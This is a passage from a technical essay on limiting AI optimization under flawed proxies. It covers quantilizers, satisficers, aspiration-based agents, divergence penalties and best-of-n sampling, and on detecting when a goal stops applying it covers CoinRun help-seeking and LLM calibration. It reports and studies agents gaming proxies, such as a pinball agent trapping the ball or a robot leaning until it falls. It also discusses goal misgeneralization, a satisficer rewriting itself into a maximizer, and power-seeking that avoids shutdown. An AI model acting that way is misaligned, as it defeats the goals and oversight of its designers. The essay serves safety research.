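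Its main property is that no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action within the top fraction therefore has *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, and an action below the cutoff has *Q*(*a*) = 0. If an action straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer counts only the part above it, so *Q*(*a*) is less than *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

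Σ *Q*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *D*(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

Suppose the nature reserve's wardens put food in front of the cameras 1% of the time. This raises the camera count of native birds but also spreads disease, causing a harm of 100 that the count doesn't include. The wardens' expected harm is 1. If feeding falls in the top tenth of measures by camera count, a manager with *q* = 0.1 does it 10% of the time, and the expected harm rises to 10. Any hidden harm that averages 1 under the wardens' behaviour averages at most 10 under the manager's. A maximizer that ranked feeding first would do it every time, causing a harm of 100. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the same limits in general form, as 10 times the base distribution's expected harm at *q* = 0.1 and 100 times at *q* = 0.01.

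Nobody has to know about the disease for this to work. It is enough that trusted people rarely do the harmful thing.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. A rule that keeps every possible hidden harm within 1/*q* times its base level can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely, because all the harm might come from that one action. The highest-scoring rule under that cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

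This result describes the worst case, in which each rule faces the hidden harm that would affect it most. Real harms may be less unfavourable. Designers who knew that all the harm came from feeding could forbid feeding and let the manager optimize everything else.

### How far to depart from the base distribution

The choice of *q* depends on how much harm the proxy misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into its proxy score *U* and a hidden term *I*. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the hidden term averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. In other words, a teacher may leave something out of the score, but must then respect it fairly well in the demonstrations. If the hidden term is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

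E[*U*] − *k*/*q*,

where E[*U*] is its own average proxy score.

Suppose that proxy scores under the base distribution range evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction *q* then averages 100 − 50*q*, and the guaranteed values are:

| Hidden loss *k* | Imitation (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | Best choice of *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 85 | −0.5 | 0.14, which guarantees 85.9 |
| 10 | 40 | −5 | −900.5 | 0.45, which guarantees 55.3 |
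| 50 | 0 | −405 | −4,900.5 | 1, which guarantees 0 |

When the hidden loss is small, moderate selection has a much higher guaranteed value than imitation, but severe selection loses that gain. When *k* is above 50, even imitation has a guaranteed value below 0, so an agent that cares about guarantees and has a fallback worth 0 should abstain. The calculation needs a value for *k*, which can't come from the proxy because *k* measures what the proxy misses.

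The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits, because these can offset hidden harms in the average. If the hidden term can be as high as *c*, the guaranteed value falls by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or 9*c* at *q* = 0.1. Suppose wardens use two measures equally often. One has a high proxy score and a hidden term of −1,000, and the other has a low proxy score and a hidden term of +1,000. The hidden terms average zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, but a manager with *q* = 0.5 always uses the harmful measure.

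Carey proves that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If harms have a limit and benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, and every quantilizer in between does worse. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Many important jobs may be like this. For example, a warden's routine culling decisions could each greatly help or harm a population, even if the effects balance out over the years.

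### Experiments with quantilizers

An early test appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Agents moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. One other tile had a corrupt reward, which agents observed as 1 when its true value was 0. Over a million steps, Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but earned much more true reward, though its results varied much more. Some variation is expected, because an agent that settled at random on a tile with an observed reward of at least 0.9 would choose a real goal half the time on a grid with one goal tile and 80% of the time with four. The best cutoff depended on the number of goal tiles.

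Carey used human demonstrations and more complex tasks:

| Task | Proxy | True reward | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | −1 per time step, so faster is better | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time the run lasts plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
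| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept a top fraction ranging from a half to a hundredth, and trained a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. Carey repeated the training with five random seeds. In all three tasks, the maximizer scored highly on the proxy but poorly on the true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward.

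The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than a network that imitated every demonstration, but those with larger values of *q* did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore correct for the maximizers, but for imitation it holds only in Hopper.

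These results don't match the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three in which the hidden term is never positive. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and imitated it imperfectly. Small samples probably made this worse, since the top 1% amounts to about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments are therefore good evidence that staying near human behaviour avoids the worst failures of maximization, but only weak evidence that selecting by the proxy improves on copying people. They also didn't test what happens when conditions change between the demonstrations and the tests.

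### When small departures add up

The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at every step, the factors multiply. Over three steps with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. After six steps the factor is a million, so a disaster that people would cause once in a million attempts could become certain. MIRI lists repeated games among the known weaknesses of the design.

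One remedy is to quantilize over complete plans. The agent ranks the plans and samples from the top tenth, so no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely, whatever its length. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, considers this approach intractable in complex environments. An agent can avoid listing every plan by drawing, say, 1,000 from a model of human behaviour, keeping the best 100 and picking one at random. This takes a manageable amount of computation for moderate values of *q*, the fraction of plans kept, but the agent needs a model that can predict each plan's outcome.

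Another remedy is to assume that harm adds up from step to step. If the steps are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm at each step, quantilizing each one separately still multiplies expected harm by at most 1/*q*. But some harms depend on the whole pattern of actions. Suppose that wardens trap one in ten of the hybrids they meet, and that trapping gets the highest proxy score. If there are ten hybrids, a manager with *q* = 0.1 traps them all, which the wardens had only a one in 10 billion chance of doing.

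A version of quantilization for sequential tasks handles this case better. It caps how often the agent reaches any *situation* at a fixed multiple of how often a reference policy would reach it, and it assumes that hidden harm consists of penalties attached to situations. The wardens almost never bring about the situation "no hybrids left", so the cap prevents the manager from bringing it about often. For tasks with a modest number of possible situations, a computer can find the best policy within the cap in a reasonable time. The agent must still describe situations in enough detail, because the cap doesn't protect the last hybrid if the description leaves out how many remain.

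### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits. In the same sense, a quantilizer applies about log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection to its base distribution. Some critics argue that a quantilizer therefore offers no more safety than a maximizer whose output is limited to that many bits.

Suppose a short program can generate a list of random samples from the base distribution. About one sample in every 1/*q* belongs to the top fraction, so a maximizer could specify one using roughly log₂(1/*q*) bits and do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with shorter ones more likely. A strategy that takes *n* bits to describe has a base probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a similar value of *q* could select it, and a few well-chosen bits might be enough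 to launch something dangerous.

Part of the argument shows that a quantilizer's power is limited, which is reassuring. The rest makes the quantilizer look dangerous, but only by assuming a base distribution of random programs, which there is no reason to trust. Suppose instead that the base distribution describes what wardens do, and that it gives a short but harmful program a probability of one in a trillion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 runs that program with a probability of at most one in a billion. A maximizer with ten bits of output runs it whenever it is the best of the 1,024 options those bits can encode.

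Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend towards keeping its options open. Its decision rule only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it to different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilization, among other rules, with a uniform base distribution. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes with equal base probability, and it is switched off in only one of them. A quantilizer with a randomly chosen goal then ends up switched off only one time in ten, whatever *q* is. Lowering the pressure to optimize doesn't change this, but a different base distribution can. If trusted people nearly always let themselves be relieved at the end of a shift, a quantilizer based on their behaviour has only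 a limited chance of doing otherwise.

### When the base distribution is unfamiliar too

Both replies assume that the base distribution does little harm, which may no longer be true in a new situation. If trusted people cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most 1% of the time. If unfamiliar conditions raise the human rate to 1%, the quantilizer's limit rises to 100%, so the guarantee no longer provides any protection.

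The wardens' records contain no decisions about hybrids. The manager could train a model on those records to predict what a warden would do, but the model would have to generalize to hybrids, just as a learned goal does. Selection can also magnify the model's errors. If one in a thousand of its predicted actions is something no warden would do, and these actions happen to have the highest proxy scores, then with *q* = 0.001 the manager might choose only from them.

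People's behaviour may still be a better guide than the goal they wrote down. A warden who sees a hybrid for the first time will probably leave it alone or photograph it, even if the written rule implies shooting it. The manager could therefore ask several wardens what they would do and choose at random among the higher-scoring proposals. This combines quantilizing with deferring, and draws the base distribution from people who know about the new situation. The ranking would still rely on the camera count, so a careful designer would set *q* close to 1.

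Like the worst-case planner, a quantilizer also never moves the birds to an enclosure if no warden would, whatever the value of *q*.

### Satisficing

An older idea is the *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. It doesn't need a base distribution. If its target is 200 native birds, it has no reason to cover the country with nest boxes to get 200,000.

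A satisficer has no reason to avoid maximizing, because every option above its threshold is acceptable. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among those options. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that this is dangerous in an agent that can modify itself. For a given goal, a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. A satisficer with a difficult target could therefore meet it by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be easier than working out a plan.

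A comment on the essay gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet her target. A contestant on a game show wants an expected 9 paperclips. The show tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then offers 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings before the toss are 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected winnings to 9.

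Other commenters objected that the satisficer could instead choose a complete strategy at the start and would then not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in this case. Another suggestion was to cap the utility function so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The agent then gains nothing from extra paperclips, but it is still a maximizer and may go to great lengths to make sure that it has nine.

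MIRI presents quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing that can avoid Armstrong's problem, which is that building a maximizer is often a good way to satisfice. If people in the agent's position almost never hand their job to an unrestrained maximizer, the base distribution gives that action very little probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/*q*.

### Aiming for a target

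Another commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested a target with an upper limit as well as a lower one. A maximizer would overshoot such a target. SatisfIA has developed this idea into *aspiration-based* agents. In the simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet any target between them. The easiest method would be to toss a suitably weighted coin and then either maximize or minimize the total, but this is unacceptable. In the project's own example, an agent that had to restore a pre-industrial average temperature might randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

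The actual algorithm mixes less extreme actions:

1. For each action, it finds the range of expected totals that the agent could still achieve after taking it, and the point in that range closest to the target.
2. It picks one action whose closest point is at or below the target and another whose closest point is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
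3. After each step, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now achievable.

Suppose an agent wants an expected total of 3 apples. A bus gets it to the market before closing time with probability 2/3, and at the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. If it takes the bus, its expected total is between 2 and 4, depending on how many it plans to buy. The target of 3 is halfway between these, so the agent can take the bus. If it reaches the market, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5, so it tosses a fair coin to decide which number to buy. Its expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The agent meets its target only on average, since on any one trip it comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples.

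Many policies meet a target of this kind, but usually only a few maximize a score. Designers can use this freedom to select safer policies, but the project found that simple safety rules don't work well. In one example, an agent needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest up to six a day. A rule that kept its target near the middle of the achievable range led it to harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule that kept each day's change moderate led it to delay, then harvest the maximum at the end. With the two rules added, it still harvested six on the first day. The researchers attribute these failures to the rules considering only one step at a time, and they propose others that look further ahead. They also warn that strictly minimizing any combined measure of danger would bring back the problem of a misspecified objective, so they keep some randomness in the final choice.

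Aspiration-based agents also have no built-in reason to avoid causing *other* systems to maximize something. The project acknowledges this gap and leaves it for later work.

A target limits how much of the proxy an agent tries to get, but not how strange its methods can be. If a flood leaves 150 native birds and the target is 200, the manager may have to take extreme measures to reach it, such as making hybrids look native to the cameras. A quantilizer would take those measures at most 1/*q* times as often as the wardens would. Targets restrain an agent most when they are easy to meet, and a change in conditions can make them harder to meet.

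### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A designer can also let the agent optimize freely but subtract a penalty from its score for departing from a reference policy. Carey warns that adding an imitation score to the proxy score for each action can still lead the agent to settle on a single best action. If actions are continuous, each one has zero probability under the reference policy, so nothing limits the hidden harm. A penalty on the agent's whole policy avoids this if it grows fast enough as the agent concentrates on rare actions.

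*Occupancy-regularized policy optimization*, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a penalty of this kind. It is the earlier method that Liu and colleagues compared with their worst-case agent, and it makes the same assumption that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward. In this framework, reward hacking happens when optimizing such a proxy produces less true reward than the reference policy. With the proxy scaled as before, the agent maximizes

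*S̄* − √(1 − *r*²) · √χ²,

where *S̄* is its average proxy score and χ² is the chi-squared divergence that also appeared in worst-case planning.

The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an error. Let *T* be the true reward, scaled in the same way. Then *S* = *r* · *T* + √(1 − *r*²) · *W*, where the error *W* averages 0 under the reference policy, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with *T*. When the agent changes its behaviour, its average error can rise to at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting this maximum, multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), from the agent's average proxy score gives a lower limit on *r* times its average true reward. If that limit is positive, the agent is certain to do better on average than the reference policy.

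Liu and colleagues' worst-case formula gives a tighter limit, but algebra shows that both limits are positive for the same policies, those with *S̄* greater than √(1 − *r*²) · √χ². The methods rank these policies differently.

This condition also applies to quantilizers, for which χ² = 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, sampling from the top half is certain to beat the reference policy only when the correlation *r* is above about 0.60. The threshold rises to 0.81 for the top tenth and 0.96 for the top hundredth, so strong selection requires a very good proxy. An agent can always use a positively correlated proxy safely, however, by multiplying each action's base probability by 1 + *c* · *S*, with *c* small enough to avoid negative probabilities. Its true reward then rises by exactly *c* · *r*. In a task with many steps, though, the agent may be unable to reach situations in the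 proportions this method requires.

Developers often measure departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. Because of the logarithm, large increases in the probability of rare actions raise the divergence relatively little. The table compares three ways of departing from a base distribution with very many possible actions. Best-of-10 sampling draws ten actions and takes the one with the highest score.

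| Behaviour | Largest increase in any action's probability | χ² | KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 10 times | 9 | 3.3 |
| Best-of-10 sampling | 10 times | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Copy the base, but raise a one-in-a-million action to 1% | 10,000 times | 100 | 0.12 |

The last behaviour has the lowest KL divergence of the three. But if the rare action does a million units of harm, this behaviour raises expected harm from 1 to 10,000, while the quantilizer and best-of-10 sampling can raise it to at most 10. The chi-squared penalty correctly ranks the last behaviour as the most dangerous in this case.

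None of these measures removes the earlier difficulty with situations that the reference policy never reaches.

### Best-of-n sampling and the point where it starts to hurt

Best-of-*n* sampling is a common way to improve a language model's output. The model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and a proxy, usually another trained network, selects the one it scores highest. The method is roughly a quantilizer whose base distribution is the model's own output. It makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under that distribution, which is the cap for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

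The quantilizer gets a higher average proxy score under the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. If the proxy ranks answers from 0 to 1, best-of-10 sampling gives an average rank of 0.91, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gives 0.95. Best-of-10 sampling picks from the top tenth only about 65% of the time, because sometimes none of the ten answers is in it. But best-of-10 sampling departs less from the base distribution on average.

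*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how much selection of this kind can be done with a flawed proxy before results get worse. It relies on a theorem that guarantees at least one *hacking threshold*, a point where further selection by the proxy starts to lower the true reward. Besides ordinary best-of-*n*, the paper considers two gentler or more adjustable methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws *n* answers and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-Poisson* makes the number of answers random, so designers can adjust the average smoothly rather than in whole steps. In a toy example where the true reward was known, the paper's tuning procedure found the threshold exactly.

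A simple case shows how a threshold arises. Let *u* be an answer's rank by the proxy, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its true value is *u* − *u*¹². Value then rises with rank for most answers but collapses near the top, where the highest scores come from exploiting the proxy. Suppose also that conditions later change and the proxy begins to fail sooner, so that the true value is *u* − *u*⁴:

| Number of answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
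|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank by the proxy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Average true value in familiar conditions | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average true value after the change | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The average rank rises throughout, so designers can't tell from the proxy where to stop and need some measurement of true value to find the threshold. In familiar conditions, they would draw three or four answers, which do equally well. After the change, drawing four answers is no better than taking the first one, but they would have to measure true value again to find that out.

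## Can an agent tell that its goal has stopped applying?

A quantilizer limits its optimization in every decision, whether or not anyone notices that the proxy has failed. An agent that abstains or asks for help usually does so only when something triggers it. If the trigger never fires, the agent behaves as though it had no fallback, so the value of these fallbacks depends on what the agent can detect.

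### Three things a detector might detect

An input can be unfamiliar, a prediction can be uncertain, and a goal can fail to fit the situation. Each of these can happen without the other two:

| What the reserve's cameras record | Unfamiliar input? | Uncertain prediction? | Goal no longer fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A native bird, clearly visible in the first snow since the cameras went up | Yes | No | No |
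| A blurred bird at dusk, like thousands of earlier ones | No | Yes | No |
| A hybrid that looks just like a native bird | No | No | Yes |

In the snow, the manager labels the bird correctly and should guard its nest as usual. At dusk, it can't tell which kind of bird is in the picture, but it has instructions for both kinds. It labels the hybrid "native" with high confidence, and nothing in the picture shows that the wardens never decided what to do about hybrids. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would go off in the snow but not for the hybrid.

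Even in familiar conditions, a measure of unfamiliarity can predict a model's mistakes less well than a measure of uncertainty. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes with 92.9% accuracy, then compared ways of predicting its mistakes. It scored each one by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer (50% is chance). The network's own confidence reached 92%. The distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class reached only 82%, and adding this distance to two confidence measures lowered their joint result from 92% to 88%. An image can evidently be unusual for its class and still easy to label. The study covered one network, one dataset and one simple measure of distance, and it did not test changed conditions.

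Goal misgeneralization is especially hard to detect through signs of uncertainty, because an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place may never hesitate.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a detector could help the CoinRun agent that runs to the wall. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At every step, it could either act on its own or ask the expert to choose that one action.

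The researchers compared seven detectors. Five used the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions, for instance by checking whether even the most likely action had a low probability. The other two used Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what typical training observations look like and scores new ones by how much they differ. One examined the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation of it.

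All seven detectors raised the agent's average reward. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the five action-based detectors and about as well as the two that used Deep-SVDD.

The action-based detectors triggered requests at the wrong time. The agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Moving the coin also hardly changed how often the agent was unsure. The researchers set each threshold using the training levels, and a threshold that would have made the agent ask on 20% of steps there, for example, made it ask on very close to 20% of steps in the new levels.

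Trinh and colleagues also trained two detectors directly on the new levels to find out how much better a detector could do, though a real designer usually couldn't do this. Both far outperformed the other detectors, and even the expert playing alone. The detector that used raw images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The detector that used the agent's internal representation requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second detector had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often lay and where a badly judged jump could miss it.

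This suggests that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. In training, the coin gave the agent no information that the wall didn't also give. The result fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. If the representation omits the coin, no detector that relies on it can detect that the coin has moved.

In a follow-up, Czempin and colleagues (2026) let the expert keep control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. Plaut, who worked on both studies, reports that average returns ranged only from a little over 8 points to about 9.6 out of 10. The baseline was to choose at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the expert. If never asking earned 8.2 and always asking earned 9.6, handing over half the levels at random would earn 8.9. A detector is informative only if it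 beats this baseline at the same rate of asking. Deep-SVDD did not, and neither did an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks. The two best methods were asking when the most likely action had a low probability and asking with a fixed probability at every step.

### Why a fixed rate of asking did well

An agent that asks for help with a fixed probability at each step is more likely to ask in levels that last longer. Suppose the probability is 0.5% per step. If the agent happens to collect the coin after 50 steps, the level ends, and the chance that it asked for help is 22%. If it misses the coin and spends 500 steps in the level, the chance is 92%. The expert therefore takes over mostly in the levels where the agent is failing. Plaut compares this to the sensible rule of thumb that someone who has worked on a task for a long time without finishing it should probably ask for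 help.

The rule works in CoinRun because reaching the wall does no harm. The level continues, and the expert can still fetch the coin. Suppose the wall were deadly and the agent reached it after 60 steps. With a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, the agent would ask in time in only 26% of these levels. To ask in time in 95% of them, it would need a chance of about 4.9% per step. It would then hand over 92% of the levels that it could have finished by itself in 50 steps. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, which would test the rule under these conditions.

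The rule also fails when pursuing the wrong goal looks like success. A manager that wrongly traps a hybrid finishes on schedule, so the time taken gives it no reason to ask.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similarly mixed results across more environments. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control to an expert, using 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently the best, and the methods fell well short of the best policy the researchers could find by training with the expert in the new conditions.

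The agents in this test had never worked with the expert before, so the researchers had to choose each method's settings without using the expert or the new conditions. They chose them in the training environment, where the trained agent acted as the expert and a copy with much less training acted as the novice. Danesh and colleagues found this approach effective. But the undertrained copy fails because it lacks skill, so methods tuned on it may detect incompetence and still miss an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent does.

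### Confidence when conditions change

A trigger based on low confidence is useful only while low confidence goes with mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot tested whether this link holds when conditions change. Their benchmark was again a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one. This benchmark already accounts for the classifier's overall accuracy, so if a classifier falls further below it, its confidence has become less useful for separating right from wrong answers.

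Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruption, and on cancer scans from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The more conditions differed from those in training, the further the classifiers fell below the perfect ranking. They made mistakes with high confidence, so abstaining on low-confidence cases no longer left mainly easy ones. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a system that abstains needs either a ranking that stays reliable when conditions shift or a separate detector of the shift.

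The probability that a language model assigns to its chosen answer is a similar measure of confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using more than 640,000 prompts. They first checked whether the models were *calibrated*, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.9, for example, are right 90% of the time. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, assigning probabilities above 0.95 to answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Earlier research had found that models without chat tuning are well calibrated, so the tuning itself seems to distort the probabilities.

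The distorted probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues reported an AUROC of 52%, barely better than chance, for the least accurate model and 86% for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo.

An overconfident model can therefore abstain usefully if someone sets its threshold using examples with known answers. In a further test by Plaut and colleagues, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost either 1 or 2, and abstaining scored 0. By Chow's rule, a calibrated model should answer when its probability of being right is above one half if the penalty is 1 point, and above two thirds if it is 2. A model that assigns 0.95 to doubtful answers would rarely abstain at either cutoff. The researchers instead chose the thresholds using 20 random questions with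 known answers, and abstaining then improved the scores substantially. If conditions changed, a designer would need new examples with known answers, because the old threshold might no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

The study's models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old. It included no models that reason at length before answering, because OpenAI did not make their probabilities available. Later results are mixed. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that large models trained on human feedback have some strengths in calibration but can be worse calibrated on easier questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models are significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model reviewing its own decision may therefore be less likely to question it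 than the same decision proposed by someone else.

Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because each has exactly one right answer. Their results concern uncertain predictions and don't show that a low probability would identify a question with no right answer, such as whether a hybrid is native when nobody has settled what "native" means.

### When detection is possible at all

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar ones alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that this is impossible in some settings and works out when it is possible in others. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even by a more lenient standard, which sets no advance limit on how many examples the detector may need. This result holds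 even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

Suppose inputs are numbers, and the training data include 0.31 and 0.33. The number 0.32 might come from a familiar source and not have come up yet, or it might come from a new source whose values fall between the familiar ones. No finite set of examples rules out either possibility. A finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible in ordinary classification, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it is not enough here, using a case where a corresponding measure of complexity is only 1.

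Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. If the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size, designers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be enormous. If τ is a tenth of the region's width, ten well-placed examples cover a one-dimensional region, but a grid with ten divisions in each of ten dimensions has 10 billion cells.

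Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because the data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. CoinRun's raw images have no such gap. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. An image with the coin in a new place may therefore be closer to a training image than two training images are to each other. A distance measure that gave the coin more weight would help, but a designer who knew to build one could have moved the coin around in training instead.

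Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a hybrid that looks just like a native bird. To detect that a goal has stopped applying, an agent needs at least two interpretations of the goal and must notice when they lead to different actions. El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier and SeqRejectron both use disagreement in this way.

Designers can look for the same signal by training several policies or reward models and checking whether they disagree. Combining networks works well for ordinary mistakes in familiar conditions. In Rabanser and Papernot's comparison, averaging five separately trained networks brought classifiers closer to a perfect ranking than any other method. But networks trained on the same data can all learn the same wrong interpretation. If ten CoinRun agents all learn to run to the wall, they will agree in every level, wherever the coin is. That may be why the ensemble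 was no better than chance in Czempin and colleagues' experiment.

A more capable agent might detect the problem by reasoning. When it came to a coin in the middle of a level, it could work out that its past rewards fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end", and then ask which was right. This would work for an agent that is still unsure of its goal, but not for one that has already settled on reaching the end.

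### Doing without a detector

Some designs need no detector because the agent is cautious all the time. The simplest agent of this kind always abstains. It avoids the harm of acting on a wrong goal, but in Liaw and Plaut's model it earns nothing, and it never learns where acting would have been safe. Another design has a person check every action. Plaut argues that this becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and that people may be too slow to approve each action beforehand.

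Mild optimization lets the agent act, but it lowers the agent's score even when nothing is wrong. If proxy scores range evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 averages 95, while a maximizer gets 100. If the proxy matches the true value in all but one of every 1,000 decisions, the quantilizer loses 5 points in each of the other 999, or about 5,000 points per failure. It is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5,000 points of harm per failure on average. If one decision in ten is a failure, the loss falls to about 45 points per failure. Constant restraint is therefore worthwhile for an agent whose goal fails often or disastrously, but not for one whose goal fails rarely and mildly.

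Some forms of constant restraint still need a detector. Liu and colleagues' worst-case planner, for instance, uses a network to detect unfamiliar behaviour. A quantilizer doesn't need such a network if it samples directly from what people do.

A simpler alternative is for the manager to send a random 1% of its decisions to a warden, which doesn't require it to detect anything. If it treats every hybrid wrongly, a warden will first review one of these mistakes after 100 hybrids on average. That may be soon enough if the manager holds trapped birds in cages. But if it kills them and the reserve has only 30 hybrids, there is a 74% chance that all of them will die before a warden reviews a single case.

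## When each response does best: a worked comparison

Suppose the reserve manager has to decide what to do about the hybrids this season. It can protect them, cull them or wait. It can also pay a price of 3 to ask a warden, and then do what the warden names. Culling native birds would be an irreversible loss, protecting introduced ones would let them spread, and waiting does a little harm either way:

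| Action | Value if hybrids count as native | Value if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 10 | −30 |
| Cull | −100 | 10 |
| Wait | −1 | −5 |
| Ask a warden who is always right | 7 | 7 |

### Acting on a probability

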